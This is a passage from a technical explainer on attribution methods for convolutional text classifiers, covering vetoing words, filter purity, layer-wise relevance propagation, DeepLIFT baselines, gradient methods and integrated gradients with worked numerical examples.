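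The groups are less reliable than the slot contributions behind them. In the notes to their code, Jacovi, Sar Shalom and Goldberg warn that clustering "is not an exact science". However, research on language models supports the idea that one unit can respond to several kinds of text. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) examines single neurons by clustering the text excerpts that activate them most strongly and having a language model describe each cluster. Earlier work had labelled one neuron in GPT-2 XL as possibly responding to a single concept, but it responded to quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles. Across a sample of neurons in that model, the best of five descriptions distinguished matching text from other text with a score of 0.85, where 0.5 is chance. An earlier method that writes one description per neuron scored 0.64. Much of that advantage comes from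 choosing the best of five, since the five descriptions averaged only 0.65.

### Words that veto a phrase

A slot can also serve mainly to exclude certain words. Jacovi and colleagues looked for these cases by taking a filter's top n-grams and finding n-grams that differ from them by one word but score below the threshold. The following examples come from a single positive filter in the Elec network.

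| N-gram | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is extremely useful | 2.3 | 3.24 | 3.96 | 9.5 |
| is not useful | 2.3 | −3.4 | 3.96 | 2.86 |
| is extremely limited | 2.3 | 3.24 | −2.8 | 2.74 |
| not very satisfied | −2.6 | 2.17 | 5.09 | 4.66 |

"Useful" contributes 3.96 with or without "not" before it. The filter subtracts 3.4 for "not", which takes the phrase below the threshold. To distinguish phrases rejected because of a negative word from those that merely lack a strong word, Jacovi and colleagues remove the negative slot contributions and check whether the rest of the n-gram would pass the threshold.

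Pooling usually discards a vetoed n-gram, so the trace doesn't show the veto. Suppose a review contains "is not useful", the filter's highest-scoring n-gram is another phrase, with a score of 3, and the head weight is 1. The trace gives "not" a value of 0 from this filter, but replacing "not" with "extremely" would raise the pooled value from 3 to 9.5 and the class score by 6.5. Jacovi and colleagues propose marking vetoed phrases in the explanation, although their published code does not do so.

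A small slot contribution can be misleading in the same way. In the Yelp filter that detects "was super intriguing", the first slot usually holds a filler word and contributes little. But no n-gram with "not" or "n't" in that slot passes the threshold. A trace doesn't show this effect because it includes only the contributions of the words that are present, not how much a different word would have lowered the score.

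### What purity can and cannot establish

Purity measures how often a high pooled value goes with a prediction, but that prediction depends on every filter in the network. A filter with a tiny head weight can have high purity because it responds to the same phrases as a more influential filter. Purity can also be low for a filter with a large weight, which changes the class score every time but is often outweighed by other filters. With a linear head, a filter's direct effect is exactly W_kj p_j, so it doesn't need to be inferred from correlations. Purity is still useful for deciding which pooled values are high enough to be informative, and the threshold experiment provides evidence for this.

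How strict a purity level of 0.75 is also depends on the data. Suppose a network classifies 80% of texts as positive. A positive filter whose value is always above zero then has a purity of 0.8 before any threshold is applied, so all its phrases count as deliberate. With ten equally common classes, the starting purity is only 0.1, which makes 0.75 much stricter. The three datasets Jacovi and colleagues used each have two evenly balanced classes, and their code has had little testing with more classes. They do point out that purity falls as the number of filters grows, because each filter then agrees less often with the final decision. They recommend choosing the level separately for each model and dataset.

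Having more than two classes also weakens the assumption that low values are uninformative. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, found that texts on different subjects often produce different ranges of values in the same language-model neuron. Suppressing only the range for one subject did up to 25 percentage points less damage to the others than suppressing the whole neuron. Even a text classifier with a linear head can use ranges. Suppose the other filters are held fixed and three classes have scores of 0, p − 1 and 3p − 7, where p is one filter's pooled value. The first class wins when p is below 1, the second when it is between 1 and 3, and the third when it is above 3. The filter's class identity is the third class, so purity treats the middle range as noise, even though values in that range make the second class win. This cannot happen with two classes,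 because raising p always moves the prediction in the same direction.

Researchers who apply convolutional networks to DNA use a simpler cut-off that does not depend on the predicted class. They keep sequences that score at least a fixed share of a filter's maximum, which is 90% in *DeepGeSeq* and 50% in *PlantDeepMeth*. This works with any number of classes and any kind of head. But a high score on a filter does not show that the network uses that filter, and the gap between 50% and 90% suggests that the cut-off is arbitrary.

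### Heads with a hidden layer and deeper networks

The method of Jacovi and colleagues needs a linear head because otherwise a filter has no single weight for each class. *Self-interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification* (Zhao, Singh and colleagues, 2021) partly solves this for heads with a hidden ReLU layer. For a given set of active hidden units, such a head reduces to a weighted sum, so all texts that activate the same units share one set of filter weights. Zhao and colleagues call each such set of weights a local linear model.

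Their network for Yelp reviews had 150 filters and 30 hidden units, and needed 621 of these local models. Adding a penalty on large weights during training cut the number to six, while accuracy fell only from 90.7% to 90.67%. Three of the six covered just one test review each, so the other three sets of weights explained nearly all of the 10,000 test reviews. Within each set, a filter could be identified with a class. However, Zhao and colleagues rank phrases by the filter's weight and ignore the pooled value. An accidental n-gram can therefore top their list if it produces the highest value in a heavily weighted filter.

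Even identifying what a hidden unit detects is harder in networks with several convolutional layers. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting Deep Models for Text Analysis via Optimization and Regularization Methods*, studied networks with three and four convolutional layers. They used gradients to choose the three positions in the first layer that contributed most to the class score. For each position, they adjusted random word vectors until the vectors produced a similar response there. They then averaged the adjusted vectors and looked up the nearest real words. For a review praising "a good old fashioned adventure for kids", these words included "unflinching", "smartly" and "gritty", none of which appears in the review.

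To test the result, they took five words for each of the three positions and replaced the original text with all fifteen. The network predicted the same class for 93.4% of film reviews and 84.3% of news stories, which had four possible classes. The words evidently carry the right general meaning for the class, but this does not show that they describe what each position detected, since any fifteen strongly positive words might reproduce a positive prediction. The method also pushes the adjusted vectors to resemble one another so that their average is meaningful. It is therefore poorly suited to finding patterns in which the positions play different roles, such as a filler word followed by praise, or a position that rules out "not".

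### Is the highest score the one that matters?

Madasu and Rao found that networks can keep lower-ranked scores without any steady loss of accuracy on all five datasets they tried. This seems to contradict the idea of deliberate n-grams.

Both results can be right because they concern different comparisons. A threshold compares one filter's values across many texts, while Madasu and Rao compared the n-grams within a text. If a review contains four phrases of praise, the filter's top four scores may all be above its threshold, and keeping the third instead of the first still yields a deliberate n-gram. Madasu and Rao do not state whether they trained a new network for each rank. If they changed the rank in an already trained network, its filters could not adapt to the change, and the result would be stronger evidence that lower-ranked n-grams carry much the same information as the top-ranked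 one.

They also looked at which words max-pooling selected in sentences that a network with one-word filters had misclassified. In "it is also stupider", it selected "is" for nearly half of the filters, while in another sentence it selected "disintegration" for almost none. They present this as a failure of max-pooling. But they counted selections without considering the size of the pooled values or the head weights, so many of the selections of "is" could be accidental and removable by a threshold. And since the network misclassified these sentences, we should expect an accurate explanation of its predictions to look strange.

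A newer type of classifier largely avoids phrases that win max-pooling by accident. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (Dugan, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector of AI-written text that, much like Kim's network, max-pools features over a document and passes them to a linear classifier. The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts a language model's internal vectors into long lists of numbers, most of them zero. If a feature is zero throughout a text, its pooled value is also zero, so there is no phrase to explain.

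Dugan and colleagues also check what each feature responds to. A language model writes a short description of the feature, then uses it to predict how strongly the feature will respond to other documents. They keep only the features whose predicted and actual responses correlate at 0.7 or more. In their best-performing version, dropping the rest barely changed the F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms) on an outside test set, from 91.8 to 91.7. In a version that used the autoencoders without further training, the score on another test set fell from 88.9 to 80.9, so some features it relied on had no reliable description.

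## Layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLIFT

Adding up slot contributions divides a class score exactly only if the head is linear and the filters use an activation function such as ReLU. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also works in other networks, because it has a rule for dividing any unit's value among its inputs. Bach, Binder and colleagues introduced LRP for images in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2015). Arras and colleagues were the first to apply it to text, using a network much like Kim's.

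### From the class score to the words

LRP starts from the score of the target class and ignores the other classes. It then moves down the network, and at each layer every unit passes its relevance to the units that fed it. Let z_ij be the contribution of input i to unit j, meaning the input's value times its weight, and let z_j be the sum of these contributions plus the unit's bias. Under the epsilon rule, input i receives

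R_(i←j) = R_j × z_ij / (z_j ± ε)

from unit j. The stabiliser ε is a small number that takes the sign of z_j, so the denominator never reaches zero. An input that feeds several units adds up what it receives from them.

In a text classifier with a linear head, the calculation has four steps:

1. The epsilon rule divides the class score among the pooled values.
2. At max-pooling, each filter's winning n-gram takes all of that filter's relevance and the other n-grams get none.
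3. The epsilon rule divides an n-gram's relevance among the numbers in its word vectors, in proportion to each number times its filter weight.
4. Each word's relevance is the sum over the dimensions of its vector and over all the filters.

With 300-dimensional vectors and two-word filters, the third step produces 600 separate shares for each filter.

LRP is designed to satisfy conservation: the relevance in every layer adds up to the class score. The stabiliser used by Bach and colleagues interferes with this by absorbing some of the relevance, and a very large one would absorb nearly all of it. Arras and colleagues set ε to 0.01 and also add an equal share of it to each input's contribution, so the total stays the same. If their stabiliser were very large, every input would get the same relevance.

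The rule needs only proportions, so it can handle functions that prevent an exact trace. If filter A used tanh in the review "great cast good songs dull plot", LRP would divide its output of 0.99 between "great" and "cast" in the ratio 2 to 0.5, giving them 0.79 and 0.20. This division is a convention, because the tanh output has no exact split between the two words.

Ancona et al. (2017) found in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* that the epsilon rule failed to produce meaningful attributions in networks with sigmoid units. A sigmoid unit outputs 0.5 when its input is zero, and the rule divides output by input, so inputs near zero produce huge values that concentrate the attribution on a few features. ReLU and tanh units avoid this because their output shrinks along with their input. In a network whose only non-linear functions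 are ReLUs, the epsilon rule is equivalent to multiplying each input by its gradient.

### A head with a hidden layer

Suppose the same review goes through a head with two hidden units instead of a linear head. Both filters have a pooled value of 2.5, as before, and the head computes

h1 = ReLU(A − 0.6B) = ReLU(2.5 − 1.5) = 1.0

h2 = ReLU(B − 1.2A) = ReLU(2.5 − 3.0) = 0

positive score = 0.5h1 − h2 = 0.5

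The score is the same as with the linear head, and all of it comes from h1. Without the stabiliser, filter A receives 0.5 × 2.5/1.0 = 1.25 and filter B receives 0.5 × (−1.5)/1.0 = −0.75. Four-fifths of each filter's value comes from the first word of its winning n-gram, so "great" gets 1.0, "cast" 0.25, "dull" −0.6 and "plot" −0.15. These add up to 0.5.

With the linear head, "great" received 2.4 and "dull" −2.0. The text, the pooled values and the score have not changed, so the difference comes entirely from the head. While h1 is active and h2 is inactive, this head equals the weighted sum 0.5A − 0.3B, one of the local linear models that Zhao and colleagues describe.

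The inactive unit h2 receives no relevance because it added nothing to the score, but zeroing "great" would activate it. Pooling would then select "good songs", and A would fall to 2.0. This would halve h1, lowering the score by 0.25, and raise h2 to 0.1, lowering the score by another 0.1. The total drop of 0.35 is about a third of the relevance of "great". Zeroing "cast" has the same effect, although its relevance is only 0.25. If both "great" and "good" were zeroed, h2 would rise to 1.9 and the score would fall to −1.9.

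The attribution can also be unstable when a unit is close to its activation threshold. In this network, h2 becomes active when A falls below about 2.08. The class score changes smoothly at that point, but without a stabiliser the relevance of filter A jumps from 1.04 to 3.54, and that of filter B falls by the same amount. With a stabiliser, the relevance changes steeply but without a jump.

### DeepLIFT and the choice of baseline

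DeepLIFT, which *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) introduced, explains the difference between the class score and the score for a baseline input. The user chooses the baseline. The program runs the network on both inputs and records how much each unit's value differs between them. It then passes the difference in the score back through the layers, giving each input a share in proportion to how much its contribution changed. This is known as the rescale rule. At a unit with function f, it multiplies by

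(f(z) − f(z⁰)) / (z − z⁰)

where z is the unit's value before f for the text and z⁰ is the corresponding value for the baseline.

Ancona and colleagues proved that DeepLIFT gives the same result as the epsilon rule when the baseline is all zeros, the network has no biases, and its activation functions, like ReLU, output zero for an input of zero. Other baselines change the result. In the table below, the neutral baseline is the word "plot" repeated six times, and the negative baseline is "dull cast dull songs dull plot". The calculation applies ReLU before pooling and assigns each filter's difference to the review's winning n-gram.

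| Word | All-zero baseline | Neutral baseline | Negative baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| great | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| cast | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| good | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| songs | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| dull | −0.6 | −0.6 | 0 |
| plot | −0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 0.5 | 0.4 | 3.0 |

All three columns are correct for their baselines. "Cast" has the same vector as "plot", so it makes no difference compared with a text of neutral words. The negative baseline scores −2.5 and also contains "dull plot", so only the praise can explain why the review scores 3.0 higher. In that comparison, h2 accounts for 2.5 of the 3.0 points because it is active for the baseline and inactive for the review. But "good" still gets no credit, although changing only "great" to "dull" would lower the score by just 0.35. DeepLIFT can therefore account for an inactive unit but still miss the runner-up in the pooling step.

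DeepLIFT also has an optional RevealCancel rule, which treats positive and negative contributions separately. It measures what the positive contributions add to a unit before and after the negative ones are included, and averages the two. For h2 with an all-zero baseline, B would add 2.5 on its own but nothing once A's −3.0 is included, so B's average effect is 1.25, and A's is −1.25. These effects cancel in h2's output but still count towards the filters' totals, so "great" gets 1.7 and "dull" gets −1.3. These values reflect h2, but they are even further from the effects of removing one word at a time.

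According to *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023), the baseline is DeepLIFT's only crucial setting apart from the rule for non-linear functions. A related method, DeepSHAP, averages the results over several baselines, so they depend less on any one baseline, but the user still has to choose which to include. An all-zero baseline is easier to justify in some text classifiers than in others. For example, Arras and colleagues initialised words without a pre-trained vector to zeros, so in their network this baseline roughly corresponds to a text of unknown words.

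### Conservation does not determine the answer

The main objection to LRP is that many different attributions add up to the class score. When Bach and colleagues introduced the method, they defined it as a set of constraints and warned that a solution may be neither unique nor meaningful. In their counterexample, each input receives a share of the score in proportion to the absolute size of its contribution. The shares add up to the score, but they all have the same sign as the prediction.

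The table shows the hidden-layer example under this rule, the epsilon rule and the z+ rule, which passes relevance only to inputs with positive contributions.

| Word | Epsilon rule | z+ rule | Absolute size | Fall in score when the word is zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| great | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| cast | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.0625 | 0.35 |
| dull | −0.6 | 0 | 0.15 | −0.6 |
| plot | −0.15 | 0 | 0.0375 | −0.15 |
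| Total | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | |

Under the absolute-size rule, "dull" counts as support for the positive class, although removing the word raises the positive score. All three rules conserve the score, so we can't use conservation to judge which one is accurate.

For several years, researchers usually justified LRP's rules with deep Taylor decomposition. This method approximates each unit's output near a reference point where the output is zero, and treats the terms of the approximation as relevance. *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2022) showed that the method can justify virtually any explanation if the reference points may depend on the layer's input.

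Gibaru and Nyiri (2026), in *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*, offer a different justification. They treat relevance as a flow from the output back to the inputs, constrained by conservation. Among the flows that satisfy this constraint, they select the one closest, as measured by relative entropy, to a reference that specifies how each unit should divide the relevance it receives. Using the signed contributions from the forward pass as the reference gives the epsilon rule without a stabiliser, while using only the positive contributions gives the z+ rule.

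This makes the assumption behind each rule explicit, but someone still has to choose the reference. Absolute contributions could also serve as the reference, which would give the third column of the table. Gibaru and Nyiri compared several rules on an image classifier, VGG-16, and found that they all conserved the score but differed in their signs, faithfulness and stability. A tiny random change to the image altered the map from the rule without a stabiliser by 1.5%, compared with 0.06% to 0.11% for the other rules. Under any of the rules, the map can change suddenly when max-pooling selects a different input.

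Other recent work also treats the propagation rule as a choice that needs justifying. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) describes LRP as a family of rules and calls for justifying the one used in each layer. *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* (2026) gives general conditions for propagation rules. Most existing rules meet its normalisation condition. Some versions of the alpha-beta rule, which weights positive and negative contributions differently, do not, because they multiply the total relevance by a constant at each layer. The resulting relevance values can still rank words, but they no longer add up to the class score.

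Defenders of LRP can reply that its rules satisfy more than conservation. The epsilon rule also requires each share to be proportional to what the input contributed in the forward pass, which excludes the absolute-size rule. In a ReLU network without biases, this leaves only one possible attribution, apart from the stabiliser and any ties in pooling. That attribution consists of the terms in the weighted sum that the network computed for this text. The reply is convincing if the question is how the network arrived at its score, but it does not help predict what would happen if the text changed, as Gibaru and Nyiri also point out.

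### Two classifiers with the same accuracy

Arras and colleagues used LRP to compare two classifiers trained on 20 Newsgroups, a set of forum posts on twenty topics. One was a CNN with 800 two-word filters, which classified 80.19% of the 7,532 test posts correctly. The other was a linear support vector machine (SVM), which gives each word a weight for each topic and ignores word order. It classified 80.10% correctly, about seven fewer posts.

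The explanations showed that the CNN and the SVM relied on different words. For each topic, Arras and colleagues ranked the words in the test posts by relevance. The CNN's top words included "spacecraft", "orbit" and "NASA" for space, and "symptoms" and "treatments" for medicine. The SVM's top twenty for space included the names "pat", "henry" and "nicho". The word "nicho" appeared in only nine training posts, all about space, and 79.1% of the occurrences of "henry" were in posts about space. In the SVM's list for medicine, "she" ranked twentieth, largely because one test post used it 18 times.

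The SVM's reliance on these names matters because it may cause the classifier to fail on posts by other people. Accuracy alone would not have revealed this difference between the two models. The CNN could also use words that were missing from its training posts. It gave relevance to "weightlessness" in a post about space because the word's pre-trained vector resembles those of related words. The SVM had no weight for the word.

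Arras and colleagues also compared the CNN and the SVM on a single post about space. When they explained the score for medicine, much of the SVM's relevance went to "the", "is" and "of", while "sickness" and "distress" counted against that topic. The CNN's relevance was concentrated on fewer and more meaningful words, which they attribute to max-pooling.

The SVM's odd-looking signs may come partly from the explanation method, because Arras and colleagues split the topic's bias equally among the words, which can reverse the sign of a small contribution.

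### The explanatory power index

To put a number on such comparisons, Arras and colleagues devised the explanatory power index. They first explain the score of each post's predicted topic, then use the relevance to turn the post into a single summary vector. In the version that performed best, each number in a word's vector is multiplied by its own relevance before the words are added together:

d_i = Σ_t R_it x_it

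Here x_it is the i-th number in the vector of word t, and R_it is its relevance. The summary vectors are scaled to the same length, and half of them are classified by their nearest neighbours in the other half. The index is the average accuracy over ten random splits, using the number of neighbours that works best.

| Source of the weights | Form of the summary vector | Index |
|---|---|---|
| CNN, LRP | word vectors, weighted by dimension | 0.8076 |
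| CNN, squared gradients | word vectors, weighted by dimension | 0.7993 |
| CNN, LRP | word vectors, weighted by word | 0.7847 |
| CNN, squared gradients | word vectors, weighted by word | 0.7767 |
| SVM, LRP | one entry per vocabulary word | 0.7978 |
| TFIDF | one entry per vocabulary word | 0.7592 |
| TFIDF | word vectors, weighted by word | 0.6816 |
| No weighting | word vectors | 0.6208 |

TFIDF gives more weight to words that are frequent in a post but rare in the collection, and does not use a trained classifier. LRP's advantage over TFIDF is large and statistically significant at the 5% level. The CNN's advantage over the SVM is significant only at the 10% level, although the CNN's vectors have 300 entries and the SVM's have 70,631.

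The index shows that relevance is useful for building compact summaries that group documents by topic, but not that the relevance is faithful to the classifier. Because the relevance explains the predicted topic, the summary vector can encode the classifier's prediction. If a method ignored the reasons for a prediction and chose relevance scores that gave all posts with the same predicted topic the same summary vector, a post's nearest neighbours would mostly belong to its predicted topic. The index would then be about 0.80, the accuracy of the CNN and almost as high as the score for LRP. TFIDF has no access to the predictions, so part of its lower score comes from lacking this information about the topic.

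The index also depends on agreement with the true topic, which Jacovi and Goldberg exclude from tests of faithfulness. When the CNN misclassifies a post, a faithful explanation emphasises the words that led to the wrong topic. This can move the summary vector towards the wrong neighbours and lower the index.

The index also does not distinguish between explanations that differ substantially. Arras and colleagues compared LRP with squared gradients on 1,165 test posts about space, medicine and computer graphics. The two methods chose the same top word in 81.9% of the posts but the same top four in only 4.0%, yet their indices differ by less than one percentage point. The best result for each method also uses a separate weight for every dimension, whereas a reader sees only one number per word.

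### Testing relevance on reviews and bank documents

Xiong, Ni'mah and colleagues (2018), in *Looking Deeper into Deep Learning Model*, ran a similar comparison on Yelp reviews, complaints to US financial companies, and a bank's reports on the risk posed by its customers. They weighted each word's vector by its relevance, averaged the vectors over a document, and trained other classifiers on the result. For the gradient version, they summed the signed gradients over the dimensions of each word's vector. The table gives the percentage accuracy of nearest-neighbour classification.

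| Documents | No weighting | LRP | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | 72.5 | 92.75 | 69.25 |
| Financial complaints | 25.74 | 58.38 | 58.38 |
| Bank reports | 94.59 | 100 | 94.59 |

LRP has a large advantage on Yelp, but its result on the bank reports is less convincing. All the percentages for those reports correspond to whole numbers out of 37, so the test set probably had only 37 reports, and the gap between 94.59% and 100% would be two reports. Xiong and colleagues attribute LRP's success to larger weights on words relevant to the actual class. If they used the true class as the target class, the weights could have revealed the correct class to the second classifier.

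In another experiment, which comes closer to testing faithfulness, Xiong and colleagues added up the relevance of each word-vector dimension over a whole document, set the most relevant dimensions to zero for every word, and ran the original CNN again. With 100 dimensions removed, accuracy on positive Yelp reviews fell to 6.7% when they ranked the dimensions by LRP, but stayed at 97.9% when they used gradients and 96.3% when they chose at random. LRP had therefore identified dimensions the network depended on, but the experiment doesn't test the relevance totals for individual words.

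On negative reviews, however, removing the 100 dimensions that LRP ranked highest left accuracy at 97.7%. The bank reports showed a similar imbalance. With 150 dimensions removed, accuracy fell to 6.02% for low-risk customers but only to 89% for high-risk ones. This may be because each network has a default class that it predicts when it finds little evidence. Removing the evidence for that class would then leave the prediction unchanged, so the test could not show whether the relevance scores were right.

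The financial complaints fall into more than two classes, which allowed a more specific test. Xiong and colleagues took 415 complaints that the CNN had correctly assigned to bank accounts and removed 150 dimensions from each. When they ranked the dimensions by LRP relevance for bank accounts, the CNN reassigned 37 complaints to credit reporting. When they ranked them by how much more relevant they were to bank accounts than to credit reporting, it reassigned 100. Making the same comparison with credit cards instead of credit reporting raised the number reassigned to credit cards from 36 to 86.

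## Gradients, Grad-CAM and deconvolution

Training a neural network requires gradients, which measure how steeply an output changes as each of its inputs changes. Deep learning libraries calculate them with a backward pass from the output to the inputs. A backward pass from a class score to the word vectors takes a line or two of code and, unlike LRP or DeepLIFT, needs no special rule for each layer.

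In a one-layer classifier with a linear head, the gradient for the word at position t is

∂s_k/∂w_t = Σ_j W_kj f_j(t − i_j + 1)

where the sum runs over the same filters as in the exact trace. For the review "great cast good songs dull plot", whose positive score is 0.5 with the linear head, the gradient is (1.2, 0) for "great", (0, 0.6) for "cast", (1, 0) for "dull" and (0, −0.5) for "plot". It is zero for "good" and "songs", because a small change to a phrase that lost at max-pooling leaves the score as it was.

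The table compares four ways of turning gradients into one number per word.

| Word | Exact trace | Squared gradient | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients, zero baseline | Grad-CAM-Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| great | 2.4 | 1.44 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| cast | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 3.0 |
| good | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| songs | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| dull | −2.0 | 1.0 | −2.0 | −2.0 | 0 |
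| plot | −0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Total | 0.5 | 3.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 6.0 |

### Squared gradients

Sensitivity analysis squares each number in a word's gradient and adds up the squares:

R_t = ‖∂s_k/∂w_t‖²

Squaring removes the sign, so "dull" ranks second in the example even though it lowers the positive score by 2.0. Arras and colleagues found the same problem in a forum post about space that contained the word "ride". When they explained the score for a topic other than motorcycles, LRP gave "ride" strongly negative relevance, but sensitivity analysis marked it as weakly positive. They also note that the total, 3.05 in the example, isn't directly related to the amount of evidence for the class.

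Keeping the signs does not solve this. Adding up the signed gradient gives "dull" a value of +1.0, because raising the first number in its vector would make it more like "great" and so raise the score. The gradient measures how changing the word would affect the score, rather than what the word contributed. It includes only the filter weights for the word's slot, not the word's own vector. If a word with an all-zero vector replaced "great" and its phrase still won, that word would get the same 1.44 while adding nothing to the score.

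Ancona and colleagues illustrate the difference between local and global attribution with two investments, one of $100,000 that grows by a factor of 1.05 and one of $1,000 that grows by a factor of 10. Local attribution measures the return on an extra dollar, which is higher for the second investment. The first has the higher global attribution because it contributes $105,000 of the final $115,000. They argue that an explanation usually calls for global attribution.

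Gradients also poorly predict the effect of replacing one word with another. Changing "great" to "dull" moves the first number in its vector from 2 to −2, so the gradient predicts a fall of 4 × 1.2 = 4.8. But the score falls by only 0.6, because "good songs" then gives the highest value in filter A. For "good", the gradient predicts no change for any replacement, but a stronger word of praise with the vector (3, 0) would raise filter A's output to 3.5 and the class score by 1.2.

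### Gradient times input, and when LRP gives the same answer

Multiplying each number in a word's vector by its gradient and adding up the products gives

R_t = ⟨w_t, ∂s_k/∂w_t⟩

Substituting the gradient from above turns this into the formula for the exact trace, so the two agree for every word. If the filters have biases, it matches the version of the trace that keeps biases separate. A programmer can therefore get the trace from an ordinary backward pass without recording which n-grams the pooling selected, although the library's pooling function determines how credit is divided among tied n-grams.

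With the two-unit hidden layer from the LRP example, gradient times input gives every word the same value as LRP. Ancona and colleagues proved that the two methods are equivalent in ReLU networks. Epsilon-LRP always equals the input times a modified gradient, in which the ratio f(z)/z replaces the slope of each non-linear function f. For a ReLU, the ratio and the slope are both 1 when z is positive and both 0 when z is negative. So the two methods agree in a ReLU network without biases, as long as the stabiliser is small enough to ignore.

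Their proof also covers networks with biases, as long as each bias keeps the relevance assigned to it, but it does not cover the equal splitting of biases that Arras and colleagues use.

Because of this equivalence, the LRP scores that Arras and colleagues computed for their ReLU network were gradients multiplied by word vectors, apart from the effects of biases and the stabiliser. Where LRP did better than squared gradients, the improvement came mostly from that multiplication and from keeping the sign, and little of it came from propagating relevance.

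With other activation functions, the methods give different results. If filter A used tanh, its slope at "great cast" would be only 0.027. Before multiplying by the head weight, gradient times input would then give "great" a score of 0.05, while LRP would give it 0.79. The small score is misleading, since "great" is the main reason the filter's output is near its maximum.

### Integrated gradients

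Researchers call this problem saturation, and Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, designed integrated gradients to deal with it. The method starts from a baseline input w′, moves in a straight line to the real input, and averages the gradient along the way:

IG_t = ⟨w_t − w′_t, ∫₀¹ ∂s_k/∂w_t (w′ + α(w − w′)) dα⟩

In practice, a program adds up the gradient at 20 to 300 points. The attributions sum to the difference between the score for the text and the score for the baseline, a property called completeness. Programmers can check this sum to see whether they used enough points. In the tanh example, integrated gradients with a zero baseline assigns "great" 0.79, the same value as LRP.

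Sundararajan and colleagues justify the method with axioms, properties that an attribution should have, because they could not think of an empirical test that would distinguish a faulty attribution from a faulty model or from the side effects of altering the input. One axiom is implementation invariance, which means that two networks that compute the same function should get the same attributions. They give a pair of small ReLU networks with equal outputs for which LRP and DeepLIFT produce different values. The two networks apply a bias of −1 at different layers, and the values differ because of how the methods distribute that bias. A version of epsilon-LRP that leaves each bias's relevance with the bias gives 3 and −1 for both networks, so the objection applies only to some ways of handling biases, not to LRP in general.

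In the running example, integrated gradients from a zero baseline gives the same attributions as gradient times input. Scaling down every word vector by the same factor scales down every filter score by that factor, so max-pooling selects the same n-grams and the gradient stays constant along the path. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, proved that the two methods agree for any network without biases whose activation and pooling functions scale with their input, as ReLU and max-pooling do. Sarpong and Commey list gradient times input as complete only for linear models, but this result shows that it is also complete for these networks.

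Hesse and colleagues tested the agreement on three image networks. With biases, the two methods differed by 79% to 98% on average. After they retrained the networks without biases, the difference was at most 1.2%, and top-five accuracy fell by 0.2 to 1.4 percentage points. Someone building a text classifier could also remove the biases, but the loss in accuracy might not be as small.

In a one-layer text classifier, a filter's negative bias can make integrated gradients and gradient times input disagree. Suppose filter A had a bias of −1. Its pooled value would be 1.5, and as the word vectors were scaled up from zero, the filter would stay off until they reached 40% of their full size. Integrated gradients averages the gradient over the whole path, including this part where it is zero, so "great" gets 60% of 2.4, or 1.44, and "cast" gets 0.36. Gradient times input still gives them 2.4 and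 0.6, with −1.2 left over for the bias. A positive bias causes no such disagreement if the filter is active for the review, because the filter is then active along the whole path.

Sundararajan and colleagues tried the method on a network with Kim's architecture, trained to predict what type of answer a question about a table needs. The highlighted words mostly matched rules that people had already written, such as "how many" for a number. This agreement shows only that the explanations are plausible. The words also suggested a new rule, "total number", and showed that the network wrongly treated "charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question. A developer can test that last finding, for example by changing the name.

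### The baseline and the path

As with DeepLIFT, the values depend on the baseline. With the neutral baseline from the DeepLIFT example, "great" gets 2.4, "dull" gets −2.0 and the other words get 0. With the negative baseline, "great" gets all 3.0 points of the difference. Choosing a baseline for text is hard. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend all-zero vectors, reasoning that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, but they concede that such an input corresponds to no text. Ancona and colleagues call zero a reasonable choice, "although arbitrary".

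Recent work has made more progress on choosing a baseline than on the problem that words are discrete. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) compares three baselines for a transformer (a mask marker, a padding marker and the average word vector) and warns that attributions are reliable only with a suitable baseline. Madsen and colleagues use the mask's vector as the baseline. Their language model was trained to fill in masked words, so it learned to treat that vector as missing information. Models trained to predict the next word have not learned to treat a zero vector or padding this way. The path from baseline to input is still partly artificial, because it includes blends such as half mask and half "great", which masking a word does not produce.

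Two recent papers on language models differ on how well integrated gradients works, but both can be right because they compare it with different methods. *GrAInS* (2025) reports that it was the most reliable of the gradient methods tried. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) reports that it performs poorly on large language models, because its path runs through inputs unlike any in training, and that it needs about 20 times as much computation as the paper's proposed alternative. The concern about the path is much weaker for a one-layer convolutional classifier, because on a path from zero a filter's gradient can change only when the filter switches on or off.

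For the same reason, integrated gradients can't help with "good". Shrinking all the words together keeps "great cast" ahead of "good songs" at every point on the path. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss a similar case, the function min(x₁, x₂) with inputs of 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, while a method based on Shapley values gives each input half. They consider the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.

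Using a different path can change the result. Sequential integrated gradients, a variant described in the 2025 work on semantic markers, replaces one word with a mask and holds the others fixed. By completeness, the word's total equals the change in the score when the mask replaces it. If the mask is an all-zero vector, "great" gets 0.6 instead of 2.4, the exact effect of zeroing the word. This handles whole-word changes, but only by measuring a deletion indirectly, and "good" still gets nothing. Another variant, discretized integrated gradients, uses a curved path because points on a straight line do not represent real text.

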